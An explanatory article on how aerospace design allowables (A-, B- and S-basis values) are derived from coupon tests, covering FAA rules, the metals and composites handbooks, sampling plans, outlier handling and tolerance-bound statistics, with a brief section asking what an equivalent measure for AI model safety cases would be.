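# Material design allowables from coupon testing, and what their equivalent for trained AI models would have to be

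## What is a design allowable, and what does it promise?

A design allowable is a strength value for a material that engineers derive statistically from tests and use to design structures, especially aircraft. The only sure way to find out how much load a sheet of aluminium or a carbon-fibre laminate will bear is to pull on it until it breaks, which makes it unusable. Laboratories therefore cut small standard specimens, called coupons, from some of the sheets and break them, and designers rely on the results when they use the remaining sheets in aircraft.

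Coupons of one alloy break at different stresses because the chemistry varies a little and furnaces run slightly hot or cold. Some of this scatter appears within a single batch, meaning the material from one production run with traceable raw ingredients, and some appears only between batches. The designer cares about the population, meaning everything the statistical claim covers. Here that is all the sheet that mills deliver under a given specification, including sheet they have not rolled yet. Average coupon strength would be a poor guide for design, since about half of the material would be weaker. The designer needs a strength that nearly all of the material exceeds, and some idea of how far to trust that number when it comes from a limited sample.

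The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, distinguishes a material allowable, which applies to the material, from a design value, which applies to the part. *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, a draft FAA policy statement of 2026, describes a material allowable as a "bulk material property derived from the statistical reduction of data from a stable process". Engineers get a design value by adjusting the allowable for the finished part's holes, notches and surface finish, and for the temperature, moisture and fluids it will meet in service. (Older FAA texts use "material design value" for much the same thing as an allowable.) The process must be stable because, if a mill changes how it makes the sheet, results from the old coupons may no longer apply to the new product.

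### A-basis, B-basis and S-basis

Each published allowable carries a letter that indicates the statistical claim behind it. The letters are based on two tolerance bounds, T99 and T90, which are calculated from a sample. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the population meets or exceeds T99, and at least 90% meets or exceeds T90.

The 99% is the minimum share of the material that should meet the T99 value, and the 95% is how often a sample will give a value for which that is true. Suppose a hundred laboratories each bought sheet of the same alloy, tested the same number of coupons and computed a T99. About 95 of them would get a value that at least 99% of all the sheet meets. The other five or so would have tested unusually strong sheet and would report a value that is too high. No laboratory could tell from its own data whether its value was too high.

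*Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024) defines the allowables for metals. It is a short guide from Battelle, the research institute that maintains the American handbook of metal allowables. B-basis is T90. A-basis is the lower of T99 and the specification minimum, the strength that material must reach before a producer may sell it under the specification. A designer cannot safely count on more than that minimum, because a mill whose sheet has been well above it for years could start making weaker sheet that still meets the specification. S-basis is a T99 from a sample that is too small for A-basis or that fits the assumed statistical distribution too poorly.

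None of these values guarantees the strength of a particular sheet. An A-basis value also does not show how weak the weakest 1% is, and it applies only to material made to the same specification and by the same process as the coupons.

### The legal requirement

For large airliners, US law requires these bounds in section 25.613 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, eCFR's *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*, requires strength properties to be based on enough tests of material that meets approved specifications. Where the load ends up in a single member whose failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, the design value must assure the material's strength with 99% probability and 95% confidence, which calls for an A-basis value. In redundant structure, where other members would safely take over the load of one that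 fails, 90% probability with 95% confidence is enough, so a B-basis value can be used.

Redundant structures can use the looser bound because one weak member doesn't cause the whole structure to fail. Suppose a joint has two straps, either of which could carry the load alone, and each has a 10% chance of being weaker than its B-basis value. If their strengths vary independently, both fall short in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of joints, the same shortfall that the rule tolerates in a single strap. This calculation isn't in the regulation, but it helps show why 90% can be enough. Real joints are less favorable because two straps from the same batch tend to be weak together, and when one breaks, the other takes up its load suddenly.

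The same section requires manufacturers to consider temperature and moisture where these matter. It permits higher values under "premium selection", in which the manufacturer tests a specimen of each item before using it. It also lets the FAA approve other values, which can include S-basis values. In its advisory circular *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), which it still lists as active, the FAA offers to approve previously used S-basis values case by case, considering their source, application and service experience.

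### How the number enters a margin of safety

Engineers first work out the limit load, the highest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service, and the stress that it causes in the part. Another rule, 14 CFR 25.303, sets a factor of safety of 1.5, so the structure has to carry one and a half times the limit load, the ultimate load, without failing. The margin of safety compares the strength with the stress at ultimate load:

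margin of safety = allowable / (1.5 × limit stress) − 1

In an invented example, a part is a plain flat strap at room temperature, so the allowable needs no adjustment and can serve as the design value. The strap's limit stress is 50 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch, about 345 megapascals), and the A-basis allowable of its alloy is 86.98 ksi. The stress at ultimate load is 1.5 × 50 = 75 ksi. The margin is 86.98/75 − 1 = 0.16, which means the strap has 16% more strength than the ultimate load requires. If the coupon tests had given an allowable of only 70 ksi, the margin would have been −0.07, and the designer would have had to thicken the strap or pick another alloy. A small or widely scattered sample therefore adds weight to the aircraft for its whole life, because it lowers the allowable.

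### Why 1% of the material may fall short

One sheet in a hundred may be weaker than the allowable used in the calculation, but such a sheet is usually far from breaking. In the example, a strap that fails at 86 ksi has missed the allowable but would still carry the ultimate load comfortably. A strap would have to be 14% weaker than the allowable to break at ultimate load, and more than 42% weaker to break at limit load, which most flights never come near.

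A designer who trims the strap until the margin is zero gives up some of this room but keeps the factor of 1.5. Suppose the material's strength is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. Then 99% of the material is stronger than 88.4. With that value as the allowable and no margin, the limit stress is 88.4/1.5 = 58.9, and a sheet that weak would be more than eight standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution this practically never happens, but the distribution shouldn't be trusted that far out, because no realistic number of coupons reaches that region. In practice, a sheet with a strength of 59 would probably come from a botched heat treatment or a similar mistake, which inspection and process control have to catch because the allowable cannot protect against it.

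The argument also assumes that failure requires weak material and a rare load in the same place. In aircraft the two are nearly independent, since gusts strike strong and weak wings alike, so it is reasonable to multiply their small probabilities. Where the manufacturer has used the less conservative B-basis value, a second load path can carry the load if the first fails.

The 99% figure is a convention. Section 25.613 doesn't derive it, and a slightly different percentage with a slightly different factor of safety might work as well. The figure makes sense only together with the factor of safety and the redundancy.

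### The handbooks and what acceptance saves

Testing enough coupons for an allowable is expensive, and sheet of a common alloy is much the same for every aircraft maker that buys it, so the industry pools the results in a handbook. Rice and Rubadue's history of the metals handbook traces it back to ANC-5, a bulletin that a joint committee of the US Army, Navy and Commerce Department first issued in 1937. Battelle has worked on it under contract since 1954, and it became a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-5, in March 1959. People analysed the data in many different ways until a 1967 report set out the procedures in one place. After the Air Force cut its funding sharply in 1997, Battelle recruited members from industry, who at first paid $30,000 a year each. In 2003 the FAA took over the government's oversight and renamed the handbook Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization,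 or MMPDS.

Battelle still runs the secretariat, under an FAA contract that lasts until 31 July 2028, according to Battelle's *2026 MMPDS Industrial Steering Group (ISG) Program Renewal Letter* (2025). By 2024 the handbook had grown to 2,700 pages, with allowables for more than 400 material specifications. The current edition, MMPDS-2026, came out on 7 July 2026, according to the handbook's website, MMPDS (2026). Its first volume covers conventional metals. The second covers 3D-printed and other process-intensive metals, and each user must provide further proof for its C-basis and D-basis values. The second volume is so new that its maintainer and its seller describe it differently. Battelle's *Highlight of Changes in MMPDS-2026, Volume II* (2026) lists a new section on a titanium alloy built up from wire, but SAE International's sales page, *Metallic Materials Properties Development and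 Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* (2026), describes the volume as having no material properties yet.

Composites have their own handbook, the Composite Materials Handbook, or CMH-17. It began as the military's MIL-HDBK-17, and Document Center's *SAE-R-422* dates the move from military to industry publication to the 2012 edition, Revision G. FAA staff chair the organisation, which CMH-17 puts at nearly 200 people, and Wichita State University runs its secretariat. According to the foreword to CMH-17's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2022), members review and vote on the contents, and the FAA is the secretariat's main source of funding. The volumes are published separately. Revision H is current for the three on polymer composites, such as carbon-fibre laminates: Volume 1 on testing (2022), Volume 2 on data (2018) and Volume 3 on design and analysis (October 2025). The volumes on metal-matrix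 and sandwich composites date from 2013. Volume 5, on ceramic composites, reached Revision B in August 2026 and now has its first data set, but Wichita State University's *Composite Materials Handbook update to Volume 5 expands critical guidance and data* (2026) describes that set as interim and without B-basis allowables, so a strength published in the handbook is not necessarily an allowable.

The benefit of using a published value has changed with the rule. Before 1990, section 25.613 and a companion section required manufacturers to use the A or B values in the military handbooks unless the FAA specifically approved others. A 1990 amendment replaced the named handbooks with probability and confidence levels, so even manufacturers using MIL-HDBK-5 needed a special finding of equivalent safety. The FAA removed that burden in 2003. Its *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties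 and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003) lists the options a manufacturer would otherwise have: run a test programme for each material, product form and heat treatment, test structural parts by sampling, or devise another method and request the special finding. The FAA put the initial cost of the last and cheapest option at $100,000 to $150,000, and so estimated that a handbook value saves at least $100,000 for each initial aircraft certification. That estimate comes from the FAA's cost-benefit analysis of its own rule and is in 2003 prices, but it seems cautious as a minimum.

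The 2026 draft policy continues this arrangement. The FAA accepts A-basis and B-basis values for conventional metals without a further showing of compliance, and it says the handbook spares both the agency and applicants repeated reviews of strength data. Applicants must still adjust the values for their own parts. They may also choose not to use the handbook, but Jackson (2007) says in *Definition of Design Allowables for Aerospace Metallic Materials* that the designer must then have enough data to verify the allowables.

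### The question for AI models

An engineer argues that a particular aircraft is strong enough by citing tests on coupons that were scrapped long ago and came from sheets that are not in that aircraft. This inference holds because a specification and a stable process keep the tested sheets and those in the aircraft in the same population.

An argument of that form would be useful for AI models too. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the system is a model, which developers train using a training recipe, meaning the data, code, settings and procedure. Each execution of the recipe, with its own random seed, is a training run and produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The obvious candidate to replace strength is a failure rate, the share of uses, drawn from a stated distribution,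 in which the model does a specified unacceptable thing.

Testing a model before releasing it is closer to premium selection than to using an allowable, since the evidence comes from the item that goes into service. This is easier with models than with metal because testing does not break a model and every copy has the same weights. The main reason to want allowables for AI anyway is to reduce testing. Rare failures take a great many trials to measure, and if nothing carries over from earlier models, developers have to start from zero with each new one. Load is also a difficulty, because a gust is no more likely to hit a weak wing than a strong one, but people who want to misuse a model look for the inputs on which it fails.

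Engineers can use a published allowable to support an argument about one aircraft with tests of other material. What property could AI developers measure, and in which population of models, so that any of them could use the same shared measurements to support an argument about their own model?

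## How are coupons chosen so that they stand for all of the material?

Most of the models that a shared AI measurement would need to cover won't exist yet when developers make the measurement. Aircraft makers have the same problem because an allowable also has to cover material that suppliers haven't produced yet. Laboratories can't sample future production at random, so they build a sample that contains the kinds of variation they expect later, such as different lots of raw material and different oven runs. They then rely on the supplier to keep the process the same. The FAA says in its 2003 advisory circular that coupons should come from material made by production processes. A specially prepared research batch might be better than anything a customer receives.

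### From resin to coupon

The compression strength of a carbon-fibre laminate is a useful example because so much can affect it. The fibres carry most of the load, and the resin has to hold them straight. A supplier soaks the fibres in partly cured resin and ships the result, called prepreg, in rolls. The aircraft company stacks layers of prepreg, seals them in a vacuum bag and cures them in an oven or an autoclave (a pressurised oven). The material isn't finished until it has cured, so its strength depends on both companies' work.

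Tomblin, Ng and Raju (2001) set out a sampling plan for such laminates in *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems*, which they wrote for the FAA with small aircraft in mind. They define a batch as a uniform quantity of resin that the maker mixes in one operation from traceable ingredients. No two batches in a test programme may share a fibre lot or a resin lot. A supplier who restarts the line with the same ingredients has technically begun a new batch of prepreg, but the plan doesn't allow both batches in one programme. Tomblin and colleagues also discourage suppliers from swapping a minor resin ingredient just to create a separate lot.

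For a B-basis compression value, the plan uses three batches of material. The fabricator makes two panels from each batch and cures them in separate cycles, and the laboratory cuts three coupons from each panel, for a total of 18. A fuller plan, for both A-basis and B-basis values, uses five batches with eleven coupons from each, or 55 in total, again with at least two cure cycles per batch. Tomblin and colleagues consider both plans valid for either kind of value, but they expect the fuller one to give higher and more stable allowables. These counts cover one property in one condition. Testing the other strengths, the stiffnesses, and the extremes of temperature and moisture brings even the smaller plan to at least 290 coupons.

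The plan dates from 2001, and the FAA has since updated it in *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems; Updated Procedure*. The numbers of batches are still in use. The National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP), which runs a shared database of composite properties at Wichita State University, works with qualification data sets of three or five batches, according to its operating procedure (Ng and Tomblin, 2017). A newer procedure for defence materials, NCAMP (2025), sets no general number of batches and leaves the amount of data to a separate appendix for each manufacturing process.

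In the process Ng and Tomblin describe, panels are made only after the participants have approved the test plan and the specifications. Inspectors check the panels for thickness, warping and the direction of the outer layers, scan them with ultrasound, and send them to be machined into coupons. An engineer from outside the department that does the work then watches some of the tests, typically on at least one coupon for each test method and condition, and accepts or rejects the data.

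The laboratory selects at random only at the cutting stage, when it picks coupons from within each panel. Every coupon gets a name that records its batch, panel and cure cycle. Tomblin and colleagues suggest drawing slanted lines across a panel before cutting it, so that someone can later put the pieces back in order and see where an odd result came from.

They also say that coupons shouldn't come from areas of a panel that look doubtful to the eye or on a scan. This removes some weak material before testing. That is defensible if the factory rejects real parts for the same flaws, but otherwise the tests measure a better material than the one in the aircraft.

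### Why batches count separately from coupons

In an example set of compression results from Tomblin and colleagues, the 18 coupons tested at room temperature broke at between 91.5 and 104.5 ksi, with a mean of 98.2 ksi. The averages for the three batches work out to 100.1, 99.2 and 95.2 ksi. The strongest coupon in the third batch broke at 99.7 ksi, which is below the first batch's average.

If the laboratory had bought only the first batch and cut all 18 coupons from it, it would probably have reported a stronger material than customers would get. Breaking a thousand coupons from that batch would only have measured the same batch more precisely. Likewise, testing more coupons from panels that share a cure cycle only measures the material from that cycle more precisely.

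Three batches is still a very small sample of all the batches a supplier will make, and they may be more alike than later ones. *Tenax®-E TPWF PEEK-HTA40 E13 3K 5HS Material Allowables Statistical Analysis Report* (Chavez-Salas, 2023), an NCAMP analysis of one carbon-fibre fabric, explains that suppliers usually make all the qualification material within two or three weeks. Some of the raw ingredients may come from the same production batch. The material batches are then not really separate, so the measured scatter is too small and the allowable too high.

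NCAMP corrects for this with a rule from the composites handbook that adds scatter the coupons didn't show. The rule adjusts the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A measured coefficient below 4% becomes 6%, one between 4% and 8% becomes half its value plus four percentage points, and anything higher stays the same. The room-temperature coupons in the example had a coefficient of 3.95%, so the rule would raise their standard deviation from 3.9 to 5.9 ksi. Once laboratories have tested roughly 8 to 15 production batches, they may go back to using the scatter they measured.

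This correction seems sensible, because the calculation behind "95% confidence" assumes the coupons are a fair sample of the population, and the people who collected them suspect that they aren't. But the extra scatter comes from experience with other composites, so the published number for a new material is partly a measurement and partly a judgement about how such materials usually behave.

### The minimums for metals

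The metals handbook requires coupons from a minimum number of heats and lots. A heat is the metal from one melt, and a lot is a quantity of product that the mill processes together. *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (Rubadue, 2015), a presentation by the handbook's programme manager at Battelle, gives the minimums for tensile properties. They appear here beside the minimums for composite compression strength.

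| Material and method | Separate production | Coupons | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, smaller plan | 3 batches | 18 | B-basis |
| Composite, fuller plan | 5 batches | 55 | A-basis and B-basis |
| Metal, fitted distribution | 10 heats, 10 lots | 100 | A-basis and B-basis |
| Metal, distribution-free | 10 heats, 10 lots | 299 | A-basis |
| Metal, specification minimum | 3 heats | 30 | S-basis |

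Metal strengths don't follow a normal distribution, according to Rubadue, and it takes at least 100 results to tell how lopsided the distribution is. If no standard curve fits, the analyst needs 299 results, the smallest sample in which the weakest coupon's strength can serve as T99.

Composites are tested with fewer coupons than metals because of cost, even though Tomblin and colleagues say composites vary more. A laminate has different strengths along and across its fibres, so there are more properties to test, and each test is expensive. Designers usually have to accept a lower allowable because the sample is small.

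Rubadue also warns that differences between producers are "often significant". A hundred coupons from ten heats at a single mill would meet the minimums in the table but could still misrepresent the metal from a second mill. This matters for a handbook value because any buyer of the alloy can use it, whichever mill supplied the metal. Composite allowables cover a narrower population. Most of NCAMP's lists of approved products contain one material from one manufacturer, as Ng and Tomblin note, so the population is that product cured in the specified way.

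### What a standard test fixes

Breaking stress depends on the test method as well as the material. A thin strip under compression, for instance, tends to bow sideways and buckle at a load that depends more on its length and stiffness than on its strength. Laboratories have to use the same procedure for their results to belong in one data set.

The compression method in the 2001 plan comes from a suppliers' association. The coupon is half an inch (13 mm) wide and, for prepreg with all its fibres in one direction, about 0.04 inches (1 mm) thick. The laboratory glues on reinforcing tabs, through which the machine applies the load. The short bare stretch between the tabs, called the gauge section, is where the coupon should break. The accumulated error in fibre direction must stay within a quarter of a degree. Tomblin and colleagues call this method extremely sensitive and want every dimension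 of every such coupon checked. For most other tests, checking one coupon from each piece of panel is enough.

The laboratory also controls the coupons' temperature and moisture. For tests at 180°F (82°C), it preheats the chamber, brings the coupon to temperature within five minutes and keeps it within 5°F of the target during the test. "Wet" coupons first sit in warm, humid air until their companion pieces have almost stopped gaining weight.

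The FAA recognises the published methods of several standards bodies, those in the accepted handbooks, and methods in a test plan that it has approved. A strength value therefore depends on the test method as well as the material. A standard method can also give repeatable results that are unsuitable for design. The 2001 plan includes a quick shear test on a short beam, but only for quality control, and its results may not be used as the material's shear strength between layers.

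### Coupons that break in the wrong way

A test result doesn't count if the tabs come off or the coupon slips in the grips, bends when it shouldn't, or breaks outside the gauge section. The recorded load then reflects the glue or the alignment of the fixture, so including it would lower the allowable for a reason unrelated to the aircraft.

This rule lets the laboratory influence the result somewhat, because many botched tests produce low numbers. An honest laboratory uses the broken pieces and the test records to decide whether a failure is valid, and it would reject a coupon that broke at the tab even if its result looked normal.

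Tomblin and colleagues take their grounds for discarding a result from the military's composites handbook. The hardest one to defend allows the laboratory to drop a coupon that broke in the gauge section by a different mechanism from the rest. If the test was sound, the material itself can fail that way, and presumably a part in service could too.

### Outliers

Some coupons break in the right place and still give a result far from the others. To decide which results deserve a second look, the laboratory takes the coupon furthest from the mean and divides its distance by the standard deviation:

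maximum normed residual = largest |x − mean| / standard deviation

A result counts as an outlier if its distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation, exceeds a critical value, which is 2.652 for 18 coupons. The 18 dry coupons tested at 180°F in the example data had a mean strength of 78.5 ksi and a standard deviation of 7.51 ksi. One broke at 58.5 ksi, which gives 20.0/7.51 = 2.663, so it is an outlier by a small margin.

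After that finding, the laboratory first looks for a physical cause, such as material outside its specification, a coupon cut at the wrong angle, a badly set-up machine or a wrong temperature. It can drop the result if it has evidence of such a cause, but not because of the finding alone. If the cause lies in production, the aircraft maker also has to fix it. Tomblin and colleagues give the example of fibre with an out-of-date surface coating, where the manufacturer must make sure that the problem can't recur. Otherwise the same weak material would end up in aircraft but be missing from the data.

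When the search finds nothing, a low result generally stays. If it lowers the allowable severely, the manufacturer can discuss removing it with the FAA's certification office, though this may mean more testing. A high result stays if the material could plausibly be that strong and is removed if it clearly couldn't. Deleting a high result can raise the allowable, which makes it the less cautious choice. The deletion lowers the mean but also reduces the scatter, and in a small sample the reduced scatter can have the larger effect.

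In the example, Tomblin and colleagues keep the 58.5 ksi result. The coupon's name shows that it came from the third panel, from the second batch. The other two coupons from that panel in the same condition broke at 83.1 and 80.2 ksi, so a bad cure of the whole panel is unlikely to explain the low result. For this group of coupons alone, the normal-distribution formula that Chavez-Salas gives puts T90 at 63.7 ksi with the weak coupon and 68.1 ksi without it, so a manufacturer could gain 7% in usable strength by deleting one result. Tomblin and colleagues' own figure is different because they pool results from all four test conditions.

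An allowable is a claim about the weak end of the population, and a low result with no known cause is some of the best evidence about that end. If nobody knows why the coupon was weak, inspectors don't know how to keep similar material out of aircraft.

Suppose strengths are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and a laboratory always finds a reason to discard results from the weakest tenth of the material. With a very large sample, the usual formula would put T90 at about 95.6 instead of the true 93.6. About 19% of the material would fall below the published value, nearly double the 10% the designer accepted. Testing more coupons in the same way would only make the laboratory more certain of the wrong value. NCAMP's reports therefore identify every outlier, and Chavez-Salas says they give the reason for any that the analyst removed.

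## How do test results become an A-basis or B-basis value?

Once the laboratory has settled which results to keep, an analyst calculates a single number from them. A B-basis value has to be lower than the strength that nine-tenths of the coupons exceeded. The weak end of a sample is about as likely to be stronger than the weak end of the population as to be weaker, so using that strength directly would give a value that is too high roughly half the time. The analyst therefore calculates how far below it to set the B-basis value.

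### Two separate probabilities

Let L be the bound that the analyst computes from n coupons. A method for computing L gives a valid T90 if

P(at least 90% of the population has a strength of L or more) ≥ 0.95

The 90% is a share of the material, and the 95% is the share of all the samples the laboratory could have drawn that would give an L met by at least 90% of the material. Once the coupons are broken, L is a fixed number, and either at least 90% of the material meets it or less than 90% does.

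MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods*, a chapter from an older edition of the composites handbook, defines a B-basis value as a 95% lower confidence bound on the population's 10th percentile, the strength that 10% of the material falls below. Its example is a material whose strength is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 MPa and a standard deviation of 125 MPa. The 10th percentile is 1,000 − 1.282 × 125 = 840 MPa, which an analyst with unlimited data could use. An analyst with ten coupons needs a method that gives less than 840 MPa in 95% of repeated samples. If the ten coupons happened to have exactly the population's mean and standard deviation, the usual method would give 706 MPa, which is 134 MPa lower because the sample is so small.

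In the other 5% of samples, the method gives a value above 840 MPa, so a handbook with a thousand such values would contain about fifty that are too high.

### Bounds that assume no distribution

The easiest bound to derive is the strength of the weakest coupon. It is too high as a T90 only if every coupon came from the stronger 90% of the material. Each coupon has a 0.9 chance of that, so for n independent coupons the chance is 0.9ⁿ. The bound is valid when this is at most 0.05:

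0.9²⁸ = 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, so T90 needs 29 coupons

0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.05004 and 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, so T99 needs 299 coupons

The metals handbook's minimum of 299 results comes from this argument. The argument depends only on whether each strength falls above or below a given value, so it applies equally to pass/fail tests, including those of AI models.

The same formula shows how bad an unlucky value is likely to be. The chance that more than 15% of the material is weaker than the weakest of 29 coupons is 0.85²⁹, or 0.9%. For more than 20% of the material, the chance is 0.15%. So a B-basis value that is too high is seldom far off, provided the coupons are independent draws from the population.

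With more coupons, the analyst can use a result further up the list. In one example in MIL-HDBK-17-1F, 97 coupons were stretched until they broke, and the five lowest strains were 1,300, 5,500, 5,500, 5,700 and 5,900. No standard distribution fitted the data. For a sample of 97, the fifth-lowest result is a valid T90, so the B-basis value is 5,900. The analyst kept the 1,300 reading, an outlier with no known cause. It counts only as one low result, so the B-basis value would have been the same if the reading had been 5,000.

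This robustness requires many coupons. For small samples that fit no standard distribution, both the handbook and Chavez-Salas use the Hanson-Koopmans method, which extrapolates downwards from the weakest result and a stronger one. The method needs only a mild assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Bounds from a normal distribution

If strengths are normally distributed, every coupon helps to locate the weak end, because the mean and the standard deviation determine the whole curve. The bound is

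L = x̄ − k × s

where x̄ is the sample mean, s is the sample standard deviation and k is a tolerance factor. If the analyst knew the true mean μ and standard deviation σ, k would be 1.282 for T90 and 2.326 for T99. With estimates in their place k has to be larger, so that x̄ − ks is no higher than μ − 1.282σ in 95% of samples. Rearranging that condition gives

(Z + 1.282√n) / (s/σ) ≤ k√n

Z is the error in the sample mean divided by its standard deviation, σ/√n, and it has a standard normal distribution. The left-hand side follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and k is the 95th percentile of that distribution divided by √n. For T99, 2.326 replaces 1.282. The distribution of the left-hand side doesn't depend on μ or σ, so the same table of k applies to every material.

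| Coupons | k for T90 | k for T99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.41 | 5.74 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 3.98 |
| 18 | 1.97 | 3.37 |
| 55 | 1.63 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 2.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.28 | 2.33 |

For a material with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 6, a typical sample of 18 coupons gives a B-basis value of 88.2 and an A-basis value of 79.8. Unlimited testing would raise these to 92.3 and 86.0. Testing 55 coupons gives about half of that increase, with values of 90.2 and 83.0.

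Small samples also give unstable values. MIL-HDBK-17-1F gives an example with five tensile results of 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 ksi, which have a mean of 232.6 and a standard deviation of 11.13. With a k of 3.407, the B-basis value is 195 ksi. If the population has a mean of 230 and a standard deviation of 10, the next five coupons could easily give a B-basis value of 180 or 220. The true 10th percentile would be 217, so 220 would be too high. The handbook warns that engineers tend to treat a basis value as a constant of the material, although it would change with every new sample. It suggests testing about three times as many coupons for an A-basis value as for an equally repeatable B-basis value.

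### What the choice of distribution does

An analyst who assumes a distribution can calculate an A-basis value from 55 coupons, while the distribution-free method needs 299. There is a 58% chance that none of the 55 coupons comes from the weakest 1% of the material. The A-basis value therefore usually describes a part of the population that the laboratory has never tested, and it depends on the shape of the assumed distribution.

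The main alternative to the normal curve is the Weibull distribution, in which the share of material stronger than x is exp(−(x/α)^β). The scale α sets the typical strength, and a larger β means less scatter. MIL-HDBK-17-1F favours the Weibull for composites because theory suggests that it suits brittle fibres and fibre bundles. Metal strengths are often skewed, so the metals handbook uses a Weibull curve with a third parameter or a Pearson Type III curve.

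The analyst uses the Anderson-Darling test, which is sensitive to misfit in the tails, to check whether a distribution fits the data. The test gives the probability of a fit at least this bad if the data did come from that distribution. The analyst rejects the distribution if that probability is 0.05 or less.

This choice makes a difference in one of the handbook's examples, which has 30 compression results from ten batches, after the correction of a misplaced decimal point. The Weibull distribution passes narrowly, with a probability of 0.058, and gives a B-basis value of 104.4. A normal distribution fits much better, with a probability of about 0.36 by the handbook's formulas, and would give 109.6. The distribution-free method would use the weakest result, 107.8. The handbook chooses the Weibull value because it tries that distribution first and keeps it if it passes, even when another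 fits better. Chavez-Salas tries the normal distribution first, so under his procedure the same coupons would have an allowable 5% higher.

The gap is wider for an A-basis value, where the normal curve gives about 99 and the Weibull curve about 85. Thirty results are too few to show which is closer to the truth. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance variation in the sample, assuming the analyst has chosen the right curve, ideally before seeing the data.

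### A worked example with sixty coupons

Tomblin and colleagues work through a full calculation for the compression strength of a composite, using the data set behind the previous section's examples of batch averages and outliers. The laboratory tested six coupons cold and dry, and 18 in each of three other conditions: room temperature and dry, hot and dry, and hot and wet.

The three groups of 18 are small samples from which to estimate scatter, and the cold group is tiny. The method therefore assumes that the scatter is the same percentage of the mean in every condition, and estimates it from all 60 results together. The steps are:

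1. Divide each result by the mean for its own condition, so that every group has a mean of 1.
2. Pool the 60 scaled results and compute their standard deviation, which is 0.0649.
3. Find k. For a condition with 18 coupons it is 1.7585 for B-basis and 2.9250 for A-basis.
4. Compute the factor 1 − k × 0.0649. This gives 0.8858 for B-basis and 0.8100 for A-basis.
5. Multiply the factor by the mean for the condition.

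At room temperature the mean is 98.19 ksi, so the B-basis value is 0.8858 × 98.19 = 86.98 ksi and the A-basis value is 0.8100 × 98.19 = 79.54 ksi. Tomblin and colleagues point out that a sample of this size is really meant for B-basis values. The k of 1.7585 lies between the k values for 18 coupons (1.97) and 60 coupons (1.61) because the scatter was estimated from 60 results but the mean from only 18.

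An analyst could also treat each condition alone, with the ordinary k for its number of coupons. The two approaches give these B-basis values, in ksi:

| Condition | Coupons | Mean | Coefficient of variation | B-basis, alone | B-basis, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, dry | 6 | 107.0 | 3.74% | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Room temperature, dry | 18 | 98.2 | 3.95% | 90.5 | 87.0 |
| Hot, dry | 18 | 78.5 | 9.57% | 63.7 | 69.5 |
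| Hot, wet | 18 | 61.1 | 5.92% | 53.9 | 54.1 |

Pooling lowered the room-temperature value from 90.5 to 87.0 ksi, although it is meant to raise allowables, since a larger sample has a smaller k. The smaller k alone would have raised the value to 91.4 ksi, but pooling also replaced the room-temperature coupons' own scatter of 3.95% with the common figure of 6.49%.

Most of the extra scatter comes from the hot, dry group, and much of that scatter comes from one coupon that broke at 58.5 ksi with no known cause. Without that coupon, the pooled standard deviation would be 0.055 and the room-temperature allowable would be 88.6 ksi, so this one hot-test result lowers the room-temperature allowable by 1.6 ksi.

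By contrast, pooling raises the hot, dry value by 9%, although this was the only condition where the data were a reason for caution. If the 9.57% scatter in that group is real, about 12% of the material would fall below 69.5 ksi, more than the 10% that a B-basis value allows.

Pooling is valid only if the conditions share the same relative scatter and the coupons fail in the same way. Analysts check the scatter with Levene's test, which compares how far results lie from their group's median in each group. For the 60 scaled results, the statistic is 2.3, below the critical value of about 2.8, so pooling is allowed. This is only weak evidence of equal scatter, because groups this small can differ a good deal and still pass.

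When the test does find a difference, Tomblin and colleagues are more suspicious of low scatter than of high scatter. Their procedure lets the analyst remove a group with unusually low scatter from the pool and apply the remaining groups' scatter to its mean. A group with high scatter can stay in the pool, which is cautious for the other groups but gives the high-scatter group a higher allowable than its own results support.

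### When batches differ

All of these formulas treat the coupons as independent draws from one population. Coupons from the same batch aren't independent if batches differ, because each of them shares whatever made that batch strong or weak. MIL-HDBK-17-1F models each result as a sum of three parts:

strength = overall mean + shift for the batch + scatter of the coupon

The shift is the same for every coupon in a batch and varies at random from one batch to the next. The allowable has to cover a random coupon from a future batch, including a batch with an unfavourable shift.

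The analyst first checks whether the shifts are large enough to matter, using the k-sample Anderson-Darling test (here k is the number of batches, not the tolerance factor). The test ranks all the results together and, at each strength, compares the share of each batch that lies below it with the share of the whole sample that does. The statistic adds up the squared differences, giving extra weight to those at the two ends. It averages about 1 when all the batches come from the same population. If it exceeds a critical value, the analyst concludes that the batches differ. The critical value is set so that batches from the same population have a 5% chance of exceeding it.

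For the 18 room-temperature coupons in the worked example, the statistic is 1.66, below the critical value of 1.92. The batches therefore pass, although the third averages about 4 ksi less than the other two, and the analyst may treat the coupons as 18 independent results.

If the batches fail the test, the analyst uses analysis of variance (ANOVA). This separates the scatter between batch averages from the scatter within batches, then combines the two to estimate S, the standard deviation for coupons from many batches. The basis value is x̄ − T × S, where T lies between two values of k from the ordinary table. When the batches hardly differ, T is the k for the number of coupons. As the differences between batches come to account for all the scatter, T approaches the k for the number of batches. With three batches of six coupons each, T can be anywhere from 1.97 to 6.16.

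The room-temperature results passed the test for differences between batches, and treating the coupons as independent gave a B-basis value of 90.5 ksi. Applying ANOVA to them anyway gives a T of 3.62 and a B-basis value of 83.5 ksi. The result of a pass-or-fail test therefore changes the B-basis value by 7 ksi, and with three batches of six coupons, that test can detect only a large shift. After a pass, the analyst treats the batches as alike even though the test hasn't shown that they are.

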